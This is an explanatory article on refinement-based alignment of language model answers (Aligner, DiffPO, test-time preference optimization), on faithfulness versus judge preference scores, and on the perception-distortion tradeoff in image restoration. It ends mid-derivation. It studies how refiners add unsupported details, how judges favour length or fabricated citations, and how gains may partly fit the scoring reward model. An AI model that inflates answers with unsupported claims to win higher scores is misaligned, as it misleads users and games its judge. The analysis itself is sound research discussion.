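# Faithfulness and preference scores when AI outputs are aligned by iterative refinement

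## Preference scores, refinement and what a result can be faithful to

Refinement-based alignment improves a language model's answers without retraining the model. An added step rewrites each answer, once or several times, to earn a higher score from a judge. An invented example shows what can go wrong. A visitor pastes a museum's notice into a chat window and asks when to come. According to the notice, the east wing is under repair and will reopen in spring. The model answers, "The east wing is under repair and should reopen in spring." The rewriting step changes this to, "Thanks for asking! The east wing is under repair at the moment, so the best time to plan your visit is from early April, when it reopens."

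Most people comparing the two would probably pick the rewrite because it is friendlier and gives the visitor something to plan around. But nothing in the notice supports "early April". A spring opening could be on 3 April or 20 May. We therefore need to ask whether an answer rewritten for a higher score keeps the facts and intended content of the original, and how to tell.

The *base model* writes the first answer, called the *draft*. Its weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed throughout. The *refiner* rewrites the draft, and may be a separate model or the same model under a different prompt. A *judge* then scores the result. The judge may be a person, a language model instructed to compare answers, or a *reward model*, which developers train on comparisons to give any answer a number for how much people would prefer it. An answer's *preference score* is either that number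 or the rate at which the answer wins against a rival. *Drift* means any change in content between the draft and the refined answer, for better or worse, so it includes both the April date and a corrected mistake.

### From comparisons to a score

People often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to grade one answer on a scale, an advantage that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, gives for comparison data. Picks are not yet numbers, though. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each answer has a hidden reward $r$ and that the gap between two rewards fixes the odds:

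$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

With equal rewards, each answer wins half the time. An answer whose reward is one point higher wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is two points higher wins 88% of the time. To train a reward model, developers show it pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one, and adjust its weights until the formula assigns high probability to the marked choices. This is logistic regression on differences in reward.

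Only differences between scores matter, so a score of 7.2 means nothing by itself, and adding 100 to every score would leave every prediction unchanged. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends testing a reward model on comparisons held back from training, and treats its output as a proxy. The formula also assumes that preferences are transitive: if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should usually beat C. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical account of preference learning, reports that real preferences violate this assumption. For example, if a crowd favors a short answer over a warm one, the warm one over a detailed one, and the detailed one over the short one, no three scores can represent its preferences.

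Truth affects the procedure only through the judgments of the people who made the comparisons. If they had no museum notice, or no time to check it, a made-up date could score as high as a real one.

A prompted language model can replace the human judge, but it has its own preferences. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested reward models and prompted judges on pairs of answers that were meant to differ in one stylistic feature, such as length. In one example, the shorter answer credits regular exercise with better cardiovascular health, stronger muscles and less stress. The longer answer adds that people should exercise for "at least 30 minutes daily" and that cortisol levels fall. These are new claims, so the two answers differ in content as well as length. The models chose the longer answer in 60.1% of the length pairs. Across all five features tested,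 their choice conflicted with the majority of three human raters 39.4% of the time.

Extra detail can also make an answer seem more authoritative than it is. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) warns that a language-model judge may score an answer higher if it cites research or experts, even when the references are irrelevant or fabricated.

Preference scores therefore depend on who the judge is, and a score is hard to interpret if the judge isn't named. *DSArena* (2026), which evaluates AI systems that analyze data and write reports, compared human votes with the choices of three language-model judges on 500 pairs. The models gave more weight than people did to statistical justification and less to visual clarity, and the two rankings of the systems agreed only loosely.

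A rise in the score also leaves open how far the answers have moved from where they started. One measure of that is *KL divergence* (for Kullback and Leibler), which compares two probability distributions. Suppose the base model, asked many questions like the visitor's, gives an exact date in 10% of its answers and no date in the other 90%. After refinement, half of the answers contain a date. For each outcome, divide the new probability by the old one and take the natural logarithm. Then average the logarithms, weighting each by its new probability:

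$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} \approx 0.51$$

The unit is the nat. No change would give zero, and a jump from 10% to 90% would give about 1.76. The order of the two distributions matters, and the same change comes to 0.37 when measured from the old distribution to the new one.

Developers who retrain a model for higher reward often add a penalty proportional to its KL divergence from the starting model, to keep it from changing too much. *DIFFPO* (Chen, Chai et al., 2025) starts from an objective of this form. But the penalty limits every kind of change, so in the example above the divergence is 0.51 nats whether the added dates are all right or all wrong.

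### Three references for faithfulness

An answer can only be faithful to a particular reference, and it is easy to leave that reference unstated. For example, researchers first used "hallucination", the common name for fluent content without support, to mean text with no basis in the input. Later many of them used it for text that is false about the world, as *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) recounts. *HalluLens* (2025), a hallucination benchmark, distinguishes the two uses by the reference against which the evaluator checks the output.

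A refined output can be faithful to three different things: the draft, the source text or the user's request, and the facts. These often agree, but the distinction matters when they don't.

*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that searches the web for evidence about a draft and edits whatever the evidence contradicts. In one of the worked examples in its prompts, the draft states that breathing switches between nostrils about every 45 minutes during sleep, but the interval in a retrieved article is about 2 hours. The edit changes only the number, so the revised answer is less faithful to the draft but closer to the facts, if the article is right.

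Gao and colleagues score each revision separately for how well the evidence supports it and how well it preserves the draft. Neither score is enough on its own, because an editor that changes nothing preserves everything, including errors, and one that replaces the draft with a web page gets full marks for support, since the page is also the evidence. They also point out that a supported claim can still be false, because its source may be wrong.

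Being faithful to a source or a request is different from being factually correct. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary claiming that the agency rejected it. That summary is both unfaithful to the article and false. If the article had misprinted the year as 2018, a summary that repeated the error would be faithful but false, and one that gave the year as 2019 would be true but unfaithful.

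A user's intention can also be a reason to leave an error uncorrected. In *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith discuss a user who asks for help with the flow of an essay. The user probably doesn't want radical changes, so substantive edits to the content would interpret the request too liberally. If the essay contains the wrong year, a refiner that silently corrects it makes the essay more accurate but goes beyond the request. For a similar case in programming, Askell and Carlsmith want the model to point out other bugs it notices, without necessarily fixing them. It seems right for a refiner to treat the essay the same way, by polishing the prose, leaving the year unchanged and telling the writer about the error.

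Suppose the east wing does open on 3 April. The rewritten answer is then correct, but the notice still doesn't support it. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) uses two tests to separate correctness from support. Under the faithfulness test, an answer counts as a hallucination if the reference doesn't support every claim in it. Under the factual test, it counts only if a claim contradicts the reference or is specific and false. The tests give the same result for a correct bare answer, a correct answer with a false detail added, and an answer that is wrong at its core. They give different results for a correct answer with a true but unsupported detail added.

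The disagreement is large enough that two studies of refinement could count different numbers of hallucinations in the same texts. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers to quiz-style questions for factual correctness, then compared those labels with the verdicts of seven language-model judges. For most combinations of judge and answering model, the judge agreed more with the human labels when asked whether an answer was correct than when asked whether the reference answer supported it.

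Valjakka and colleagues accept that faithfulness is often the intended test for summaries and other tasks tied to a document. Answering the museum visitor is one of those tasks, because the visitor wanted to know what the notice implied. Even a guessed date that turned out to be right would give a false impression of what the museum had announced.

### Many sharp images behind one blur

People who work on image restoration have faced a similar problem for decades. They try to recover a true image $x$ when they have only a blurred, noisy or shrunken version $y$. *Image Modeling* (Tekalp, 2026), a review of the field, describes the relationship as $y = Ax + n$, where $A$ is the blurring or shrinking and $n$ is noise.

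Shrinking a picture permanently destroys information. In *PULSE*, Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020) enlarged small pictures of faces, in one case by a factor of 32, so that each pixel of the input had to become a block of 1,024. They produced sharp, plainly different faces that all shrink to the same small picture. Restoration is *ill-posed* in that many answers fit the data, and the data alone do not determine which is right.

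A restorer can average the possible originals or pick one of them. Suppose a gray pixel of brightness 50 stands for two neighboring pixels in the original, and that in real pictures such a pair always forms an edge, either 0 and 100 or 100 and 0, equally often. The average is 50 and 50, a flat gray patch that no real picture contains, and its squared error is always $50^2 + 50^2 = 5{,}000$. Picking one of the edges at random always produces something that looks real, but the squared error is 0 half the time and 20,000 the other half. That averages 10,000, twice the error of the flat patch.

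Much the same happens with real images. Menon and colleagues show that the restoration with the lowest expected squared error is a weighted average of all the realistic images that fit the input, which is why methods trained on that error blur fine texture. Tekalp writes that the alternative, sampling one plausible image, looks better but is less accurate. *Distortion* is the average dissimilarity between the restored image and the true one. *Perceptual quality* is how close the distribution of restored images comes to that of natural images, whatever the true image was. In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved that near the limit of what is possible, a restorer can improve one only by making the other worse.

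The museum answer is similar. "Spring" covers many dates, as the gray pixel covers two edges, and "early April" is one sharp choice among those dates. Chen and colleagues make the comparison explicitly, describing alignment as a denoising process that works on whole sentences, though they add that their method still needs a more rigorous theory.

There are good reasons to test the comparison with image restoration before relying on it. A blurred photograph shows one true scene, but a draft may have many acceptable answers rather than a single true one, and it may contain mistakes that have nothing to do with lost detail. A refiner can also state in text that a detail is missing, which can't be done with pixels. For example, "the notice gives no exact date" is both precise and true. Finally, a judge may reward warmth, length or formatting, which are different from looking natural.

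Work on translation shows that such a test is possible. Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025) applied Blau and Michaeli's theory to translation in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*. They had to extend the theory because a translator does not reconstruct a damaged original. Their example is the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett". "My teacher is nice" reads naturally in English but drops the fact that the teacher is a woman, while "My female teacher is nice" keeps that fact but sounds odd. The natural version here loses a detail, whereas the museum rewrite gained one, so even if a tradeoff carries over to text, it may take a different form than it does in images.

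## How refinement-based alignment methods work

Whether a refiner keeps "spring" or changes it to "early April" depends on what its designers trained or instructed it to do. The objective defines that goal. It is the quantity that training increases or decreases or, if nothing is trained, the rule that selects the winning rewrite. None of the objectives below measures how much of the draft's content is preserved. When the content is preserved, it is because of something else, such as the training data, a warm-up exercise in copying, or the refiner's tendency to edit the draft it is given.

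### Aligner: learning to edit

*Aligner* (Ji, Chen et al., 2024) trains small language models to correct the answers of larger ones. The small model takes only the question and the larger model's answer as input, so it also works when the larger model's weights are private.

The training data are triples of a question $x$, an original answer $y_o$ and a corrected answer $y_c$. Ji and colleagues gathered about 27,000 questions and had open models such as Alpaca-7B and Llama2-13B-Chat answer them (7B means seven billion weights). GPT-4 then corrected about 43% of the answers, people 27% and Llama2-70B-Chat 7%. Answers that already met the project's principles stayed as they were, which may account for the other 23%. Training minimizes

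$$L(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \mu_\phi(y_c \mid y_o, x)\right]$$

where $\mu_\phi$ is the refiner with weights $\phi$ and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the triples. The loss is small when the refiner, given the question and the original answer, assigns high probability to the corrected one. This is ordinary supervised training with the draft pasted into the prompt.

The justification is a short inequality. The combined system could arrive at $y_c$ from any draft $y$ that the base model $\pi$ might write, so its probability of ending there is a sum over drafts, and a sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them:

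$$\pi'(y_c \mid x) = \sum_{y} \mu_\phi(y_c \mid y, x)\,\pi(y \mid x) \;\geq\; \mu_\phi(y_c \mid y_o, x)\,\pi(y_o \mid x)$$

Taking negative logarithms splits the right-hand side into two losses, and only the first depends on the refiner's weights. Minimizing the first loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the whole system's loss.

The formula doesn't measure the distance between the corrected answer $y_c$ and the original answer $y_o$, so if every corrected answer in the data were a fresh essay, it would train a refiner to discard drafts. The refiner learns to preserve drafts because of how the annotators worked. In their prompt, Ji and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make as few modifications as possible, add no new information, and leave a harmless answer unchanged. Even so, the worked example in the prompt is a heavy rewrite. A user wants to embarrass someone in return for an insult,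 the original answer lists ways to do it, and the edited version recommends working on one's own confidence instead.

The order of training provides a second safeguard. The refiner first learns to copy by training on examples whose target is the original answer, and only then trains on corrections. Ji and colleagues call this first stage a warm-up and tried it with 2% to 50% of the training data. They report that it improved the final helpfulness and harmlessness scores, which was their reason for using it. They didn't measure whether it also preserved content, though a refiner that starts out copying leaves the text unchanged by default.

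They then tested whether the amount of correction could be adjusted. They recorded the refiner's internal activity with the opening words of the original answer at the start of its output, then with the opening words of the correction there instead. They used the main direction of difference between the two sets of recordings as a "correction" vector. When they added multiples of this vector to the refiner's activity as it wrote, its behavior ranged from copying the draft to rewriting far more than usual.

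The change was measured by edit distance, which is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) inserted, deleted or substituted to turn the draft into the output, divided by the draft's length. Average edit distance rose almost linearly with the multiple, and a straight line accounts for about 93% of the variation ($R^2 \approx 0.93$).

That is impressive control over wording, but the number of edits doesn't measure how much the meaning changes. Changing "spring" to "autumn" in the museum answer takes only one edit, yet it sends the visitor at the wrong time of year. Many edits are needed to turn the answer into "Repairs have closed the east wing, and the museum expects to open it again in spring", which would mislead nobody.

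In normal use, without the vector, the refiner often changes answers a great deal. Ji and colleagues report that correction increased the average length of Claude 2's answers from 26.5 to 89.7, so at least 70% of the refined text must be new. Many of the drafts were probably short refusals. Correction shortened Llama2-70B-Chat's answers from an average of 285.8 to 210.4, so the refiner must have removed at least a quarter of the draft text.

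Refinement can also change the advice an answer gives. In one published example, a parent has caught a daughter watching forbidden videos, and the base model's draft recommends taking away her tablet privileges. The refined answer recommends an open conversation "instead of taking away her tablet privileges". This may well be better advice, but it differs from the draft in substance, not just in tone.

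GPT-4 and human annotators generally preferred the refined answers to the drafts. Ji and colleagues measure this preference as a net win rate, which is wins minus losses as a share of all comparisons. On two sets of mostly risky questions, the 7B refiner's net win rate across 11 base models averaged 21.9% for helpfulness and 23.8% for harmlessness. The paper's headline figure for helpfulness, 68.9%, matches the average for two other tests, on empathy and reasoning about dialogues. Scores on a separate truthfulness test changed much less.

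*Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to one sentence at a time. The base model writes a sentence, the refiner corrects it, and the base model continues from the corrected version. The loss has the same form as Aligner's, with the answer so far added to the input. The rule for annotators was "Rewrite the bad, improve the neutral, and keep the good."

One of the training examples shows why correcting early can help. The problem is to find the remainder when the base-12 number 1531 is divided by 8. The draft sentence wrongly converts the number to 2,989 in decimal, and the correction works through the powers of 12 to get the correct value, 2,485. Without that change, every later step would have used the wrong number. An unsupported change would also affect later sentences. If the refiner put "early April" into the first sentence, the base model would plan the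 visit around April, and there would be no complete draft to show what it would have written otherwise.

More rounds of correction did not always improve the judge's scores. With Llama2-70B-chat as the base model, Lou and colleagues report a net win rate for helpfulness of 76.1% at three rounds and 9.9% at ten. They attribute the drop to answers becoming too wordy. The net win rate for harmlessness rose from -30.6% at the start to a peak of 36.0% at seven rounds.

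### DiffPO: learning to produce the best-ranked answer

The denoising picture of alignment that Chen and colleagues propose leads to a different kind of training target. Their method, DiffPO, starts from an unaligned draft $y^{(0)}$ and moves through intermediate versions to an aligned answer $y^{(T)}$, each version depending on the question and the one before:

$$\pi(y^{(0:T)}) = p(y^{(0)}) \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y^{(t)} \mid y^{(t-1)}, x)$$

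Each chain in the training data consists of separate answers to the same prompt, not a series of small edits to one text. For each prompt in UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions, Chen and colleagues had six models answer: two versions of Llama-3-8B, two of Mistral-7B, and Gemma-2 in its 2B and 9B sizes. ArmoRM, a public reward model, scored the answers. The highest-scoring answer became $y^{(T)}$, and the other five filled the earlier places in the chain in order of score.

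The refiner's training target is another model's answer, written without access to the draft. Suppose five models' answers to the museum visitor contain "in spring", and a sixth model's answer is warmer and contains "early April". If ArmoRM scores the sixth highest, the refiner learns to turn each of the other five into an answer that contains "early April".

Two losses do the teaching. The autoregressive loss is ordinary next-token training on the best answer, and the draft plays no part in it:

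$$L_{\text{AR}} = -\sum_{i} \log \pi_\theta\left(y_i^{(T)} \mid y_{<i}^{(T)}, x\right)$$

The consistency loss brings in a worse answer $y^{(t)}$, picked at random from the five:

$$L_{\text{Con}} = \sum_{i} \text{KL}\left(\pi_{\theta^-}(\cdot \mid y_{<i}^{(T)}, x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid y_{<i}^{(t)}, x)\right)$$

At each position $i$, the refiner predicts the next token twice, once from the opening of the best answer and once from an equally long opening of the worse one. The loss is the KL divergence between the two predictions. The minus sign in $\theta^-$ marks the first prediction as fixed, so training can only move the second toward it. The refiner thus learns to continue as if the text so far came from the best answer, even when it came from the draft. The total loss is $L_{\text{AR}} + \omega L_{\text{Con}}$, with $\omega$ set to 1,000.

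Neither loss rewards keeping content from the draft. The KL divergence in the second loss compares the refiner with itself, so it serves a different purpose from the penalty that keeps a retrained model near its starting point. The refiner learns to keep a fact from the draft only to the extent that top-ranked answers also tend to contain it.

This is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' claim that, under their objective, deviation from the base model "can be easily controlled" because the preferred answer is derived from the dispreferred one. The claim is true in the limited sense that the refiner takes the dispreferred answer as input. But a different model wrote the preferred answers in the training data independently, and a refiner's output can differ greatly from the draft it is given. Chen and colleagues don't report how far the refined answers deviate.

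The way DiffPO generates text also raises doubt about whether the draft affects the final output. DiffPO uses parallel decoding, which starts with a guess at the entire text, here the draft, and recomputes all the tokens at once, each from the question and the tokens to its left. It then repeats the pass on the result. In the published equations, the first token depends only on the question, so the draft no longer affects it after one pass. The second token depends on the question and the first token, so the draft no longer affects it after two passes. If the passes continue until nothing changes, the output is exactly what the refiner would have written without a draft.

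That argument depends on the refiner always picking the most likely token, decoding running until the text stops changing, and the draft not also being in the prompt. Chen and colleagues don't state a stopping rule, and elsewhere they write the draft as a separate input. If decoding stops early or the prompt includes the draft, some of the draft can remain in the output.

### How much of the draft is left

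AlpacaEval 2 gives a model 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from GPT-4. The length-controlled win rate adjusts the result for the judge's bias toward longer answers. The table shows the rates Chen and colleagues report for drafts from eight base models, before and after refinement by DiffPO.

| Base model | Draft | After 2B refiner | After 9B refiner |
|---|---|---|---|
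| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.6% | 39.4% | 50.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.4% | 39.9% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.5% | 42.6% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.0% | 43.9% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 46.1% | not given | 58.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 51.6% | 43.7% | 55.1% |
| GPT-4o | 53.6% | not given | 58.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 54.9% | not given | 55.1% |

The drafts' scores differ by up to 39 points. After the 9B refiner revises them, the answers are all within about 8 points of one another, and after the 2B refiner they are within 5. The 2B refiner raises the weakest model's score by 24 points and lowers Qwen2.5-14B's by 8, leaving the two nearly equal.

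The final score seems to depend more on the refiner than on the draft, probably because the refiner overwrites much of it.

Chen and colleagues also ran the published 7B version of Aligner on six of their base models. It lowered the length-controlled win rate of all six, by 1.7 to 6.5 points, so it no longer helped models of that generation, but their ranking stayed the same. In a linear fit, each extra point in the draft's score went with 0.88 extra points in the final score, compared with 0.24 for DiffPO's 9B refiner on the same six models. The slope would be 1 for a refiner that copied every draft and 0 for one that ignored every draft.

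The closest thing to a direct test involves the 8B refiner, which Chen and colleagues built from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When they trained that model on the best-ranked answers and had it respond without a draft, it scored 36.4%. As a refiner, it took drafts from 20.2% to 34.4%, from 22.1% to 36.2%, from 32.8% to 35.9%, and from 36.8% to 36.4%. The refiner seems to reach roughly the score the model gets without a draft, whatever the draft scored.

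The learning rate given in the appendix, $10^{-9}$, also suggests that training barely changed the refiners. With the Adam optimizer, which Chen and colleagues used, one step moves a weight by about the learning rate, so even 50,000 steps would move a weight by only about 0.00005. Unless the learning rate is a misprint, the refiners rewrote drafts much as the original Gemma and Llama models would have.

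The similar scores in the table suggest that either the refiner replaces much of a draft's content or the judge gives content little weight. Drafts from a 1B model presumably contain many more mistakes than drafts from GPT-4o. If the refiner kept all of a draft's claims and improved its tone and formatting, which is how Chen and colleagues describe the aim of alignment, those mistakes would remain, and a judge that gave them much weight should have left a wider gap between the scores.

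A control run could separate the draft's contribution from the refiner's. The 9B refiner would receive the same questions with the real draft, with an empty draft, and with a draft written for a different question. If the real and empty drafts lead to the same score, the real draft adds nothing to the score. To test whether the refiner keeps the draft's content, one would also compare the claims in each output with those in the real draft. Two answers to the same question often share facts, so only overlap beyond the level found with an empty draft would show that the refiner had kept something.

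Chen and colleagues report neither factual accuracy nor content overlap, in the main text or the appendix. Their evaluation on HH-RLHF, a set of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, is not fully independent, because ArmoRM both chose the training targets and scored the outputs. A gain there may partly mean that the refiner has learned to produce what ArmoRM scores highly. AlpacaEval 2 uses a different judge, but that judge isn't given the draft, so it can't penalize a refiner for abandoning it.

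### Test-time preference optimization: rewriting without training

It is also possible to refine answers without training a refiner. In test-time preference optimization, or TPO, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Preference Optimization*, use one frozen model as writer, critic and reviser, while a reward model keeps score:

1. The model writes five answers to the question.
2. The reward model scores them, and a cache stores the answers with their scores.
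3. The model compares the best and worst answers in the cache and explains in prose why one beat the other.
4. It turns this critique into suggestions for improving the best answer.
5. It writes five new versions that follow the suggestions, and these enter the cache with their scores.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat, and the highest-scoring answer in the whole cache becomes the output.

Li and colleagues describe this as gradient descent in words, with the critique as the loss and the suggestions as the gradient. They ran two rounds for most benchmark results, generating a total of 15 answers per question.

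Because the cache keeps everything, the best score can't fall from one round to the next, and a rewrite is selected only if it outscores all the original answers. The content has no similar safeguard, since the first five answers may disagree about the facts and the reward model's scores determine which ones are built on. After that, continuity depends on the model revising its existing answer rather than starting again. The comparison prompt covers strengths and weaknesses but includes no instruction to check whether a claim is true or whether the user's source supports it.

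Li and colleagues give an example in which a user asks about AI tools for 2D animation. The best first answer lists seven programs and no prices. The suggestions include adding pricing information, and the rewrite gives a starting price of $25 a month for one program and $590 for another. TPO doesn't look anything up, so the prices can only come from the model's training. They may have been right, but they are the same kind of addition as "early April". The rewrite also drops one of the seven programs, CrazyTalk Animator, though none of the suggestions was to remove it, and adds an online tool from the worst-scoring answer.

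The preference gains are large, but they shrink once the score accounts for length. Two rounds of TPO raised the raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate of Llama-3.1-70B-SFT, a model with no preference training, by about 24 points, from 16.8% to 40.5%. The length-controlled win rate rose by about 5 points, from 27.8% to 33.0%. This difference suggests that much of the improvement came with longer answers, which have more room for new claims.

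Some of the improvement can be checked against known answers. The same model went from 61.8% to 71.2% correct on the MATH-500 problem set. Rewriting also achieved more than selection alone. GPT-4 preferred TPO's output to the best of 60 ordinary samples in 57.5% of comparisons, although TPO had generated only 15 answers.

As with DiffPO, one evaluation uses the same reward model for steering and scoring. The reward model that steered most of the runs also scored the HH-RLHF answers, where the average rose from -4.1 to -0.6. As a partial check, Li and colleagues steered with a second reward model and scored with the first, and the average rose further, to 0.1. The gain therefore doesn't come only from fitting one scorer, though the two models may reward some of the same qualities.

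TPO also needs a capable model. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reward scores fell as the rounds went on, and Li and colleagues conclude that the model couldn't follow the critiques well enough.

*Textual Self-Attention Network* (Mo, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes a later variant that merges several answers instead of revising one. Its structure is based on attention, the operation a language model uses to weigh different parts of its input. The model writes an analysis of the merits of the four highest-scoring answers and combines them into a new answer. It then critiques the new answer and writes four improved versions, and the reward model scores everything again. The output is still the highest-scoring answer.

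The analysis prompt mentions accuracy as a consideration, but the model can judge it only from its own knowledge. Merging could help if one answer has the facts right and another explains them better. It could also introduce an error by combining a date from one answer with opening hours from another that assumed a different date. Since the output draws on four answers, there is no single draft for it to be faithful to.

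On gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, Mo and colleagues report a length-controlled win rate of 61.6% without refinement, 63.9% with TPO and 67.9% with their method. Their method also raised reward scores on the small Llama model that TPO had made worse. On Qwen-3-Plus, the raw AlpacaEval win rate rose from 68.4% to 71.7%, while the length-controlled rate fell from 65.1% to 57.6%. Whether refinement helped that model therefore depends on how much credit an answer should get for being longer.

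## The perception-distortion tradeoff in image restoration

The refinement methods above select answers that a judge likes, but don't measure whether the content has survived. For images, Blau and Michaeli's theorem limits how far a method can optimize for both preference and preserving content. Later work calculated, for one way of measuring accuracy and naturalness, exactly how much accuracy a method must lose to make images look natural. Some popular methods lose more than that.

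### Accuracy and naturalness as separate quantities

Let the true image $X$ be a random draw from the distribution $p_X$ of natural images. A restorer receives only a damaged version $Y$ and produces an estimate $\hat X$. It may add randomness, but $\hat X$ is independent of $X$ given $Y$. The theorem concerns cases where $Y$ does not fully determine $X$. If $Y$ did, a restorer could return the original every time, and its outputs would be natural images.

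Distortion is $\mathbb{E}[\Delta(X, \hat X)]$, where $\Delta$ may be squared error or any other measure that is zero for a perfect match. Perceptual quality is a distance $d(p_X, p_{\hat X})$ between the two distributions, and smaller is better. A restorer that ignored $Y$ and returned a random photograph would have perfect perceptual quality.

A real-or-fake test connects this distance to how natural an image looks. An observer sees one image, which is equally likely to be natural or restored, and has to say which it is. The best strategy is to name whichever source produces that image more often, and its success rate is

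$$p_{\text{success}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\text{TV}}(p_X, p_{\hat X}) + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Here $d_{\text{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, which is half the sum, over all images, of the absolute difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give each image. In the earlier example of the gray pixel that stands for one of two edges, a restorer that returns the flat patch has a distance of 1, and the observer is always right. If the restorer picks an edge at random, the distance is 0 and the observer can do no better than guess at random.

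Researchers haven't settled which distance best matches human perception. Blau and Michaeli's main result holds for nearly all of them.

### Why the best guess has the wrong distribution

The most accurate possible restorer doesn't necessarily produce the most natural images. Blau and Michaeli show why with a signal $X$ that can only be -1, 0 or 1, plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. Suppose that -1 and 1 each have probability 0.4, that 0 has probability 0.2, and that the noisy reading $Y$ is 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the probabilities of -1, 0 and 1 are now 0.197, 0.268 and 0.535. These make up the *posterior distribution*, which describes how likely each value of $X$ is given $Y$.

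The estimate with the lowest expected squared error is the average of this distribution, the *posterior mean*, which is about 0.34. The signal can only be -1, 0 or 1, but the posterior mean always lies strictly between -1 and 1, and it equals 0 only when the reading is exactly 0, which has probability zero. An observer who knew the three possible values could therefore tell restored signals from real ones every time.

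Picking the most probable value avoids averaging, and here it gives 1. This rule returns the wrong value least often, but its outputs also have the wrong distribution. A fifth of the originals are 0, but the rule never returns 0, because even when the reading is exactly 0, the values -1 and 1 each have a probability of about 35% and 0 has only 29%. It returns -1 and 1 half the time each, so the total variation distance is 0.2 and the best observer succeeds 60% of the time.

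Blau and Michaeli found the same two failures with images. They added noise to images from a collection in which 1 in 11 was blank and the rest were handwritten digits. The posterior mean was blurry. As the noise grew, the most probable image was more often blank, presumably because each digit image had a prior probability of only 1 in 59,400.

For the reading of 0.5, *posterior sampling* returns -1, 0 or 1 at random, with probabilities 0.197, 0.268 and 0.535. Over many readings, its outputs match the original proportions of the three values, but drawing at random adds error that the posterior mean avoids.

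Blau and Michaeli proved that minimizing distortion doesn't reliably produce outputs with the right distribution, whichever measure of distortion is used. It can do so in a particular setting. If the signal is never 0, for example, picking the more probable of -1 and 1 returns each half the time, as it should. But if $Y$ leaves doubt about $X$ and one restorer is uniquely the most accurate, some arbitrarily small change to the setting will give its outputs the wrong distribution. If several restorers tie for the most accurate, at least one of them already has the wrong distribution.

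### The best attainable curve

The *perception-distortion function* gives the best perceptual quality that any restorer can reach with an average distortion of at most $D$:

$$P(D) = \min_{\hat X \in \mathcal{R}_D} d(p_X, p_{\hat X})$$

where $\mathcal{R}_D$ is the set of all restorers that keep within that limit.

This function can't rise as $D$ grows. Every restorer that meets a stricter limit on distortion also meets a looser one, so the best restorer under the looser limit can't be worse. The argument holds for any measure of distortion, so the tradeoff isn't just a flaw of squared error. By itself, the argument would allow a curve that is flat at zero, with no tradeoff. That would require the outputs of the most accurate restorer to have the right distribution, and the result on small changes shows that this is a fragile coincidence.

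If the distance $d$ is convex in its second argument, the curve is also convex, so it bends toward the corner where distortion and distance are both low. A restorer that flips a coin to choose between two restorers on the curve has the average of their distortions. Its output distribution is a mixture of theirs, and because $d$ is convex, the mixture is no farther from $p_X$ than the two are on average. The best restorer at that level of distortion must do at least as well. Most common distances, including total variation and KL divergence, are convex in this way.

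Because of this shape, a restorer that is already very accurate gives up a lot of naturalness to become slightly more accurate, and one whose outputs already look almost natural gives up a lot of accuracy to make them look fully natural. Blau and Michaeli's experiments suggest that the tradeoff is milder for distortion measures that capture the meaning of an image than for those that compare pixels.

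Perfect perceptual quality never requires a squared error above $2D_{\min}$, where $D_{\min}$ is the error of the posterior mean. Posterior sampling achieves perfect quality at exactly $2D_{\min}$ because, given $Y$, the true image and the sampled one are independent draws from the same distribution. The average squared difference between two such draws is twice the variance, and the posterior mean's error equals the variance.

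Engineers measure image accuracy in decibels using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which falls by about 3 dB when the squared error doubles. The gray pixel reaches this 3 dB ceiling, since a random edge has twice the squared error of the flat patch. Blau and Michaeli noticed a similar gap among real methods for enlarging images. The most natural-looking methods had nearly $\sqrt{2}$ times the root-mean-square error of the most accurate ones, or nearly twice the squared error.

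### The exact price for squared error

Doubling the distortion is usually unnecessary. *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (Freirich, Michaeli and Meir, 2021) gives a formula for the whole tradeoff curve when distortion is squared error and perceptual quality is the Wasserstein-2 distance, $W_2$. This distance can be pictured by pairing each restored image with a natural one, using every image once, to make the average squared difference between partners as small as possible. $W_2$ is the square root of that average.

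Write $X^*$ for the posterior mean, $D^*$ for its squared error and $P^*$ for the distance $W_2$ between its distribution and that of natural images. The lowest error that any restorer can have at a distance of $P$ is then

$$D(P) = D^* + (P^* - P)^2 \quad \text{for } 0 \le P \le P^*$$

For larger $P$, the curve stays at $D^*$. Two numbers that describe the posterior mean determine the whole curve, for any images and any kind of degradation.

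The argument begins by splitting the error of any restorer in two:

$$\mathbb{E}\|X - \hat X\|^2 = D^* + \mathbb{E}\|\hat X - X^*\|^2$$

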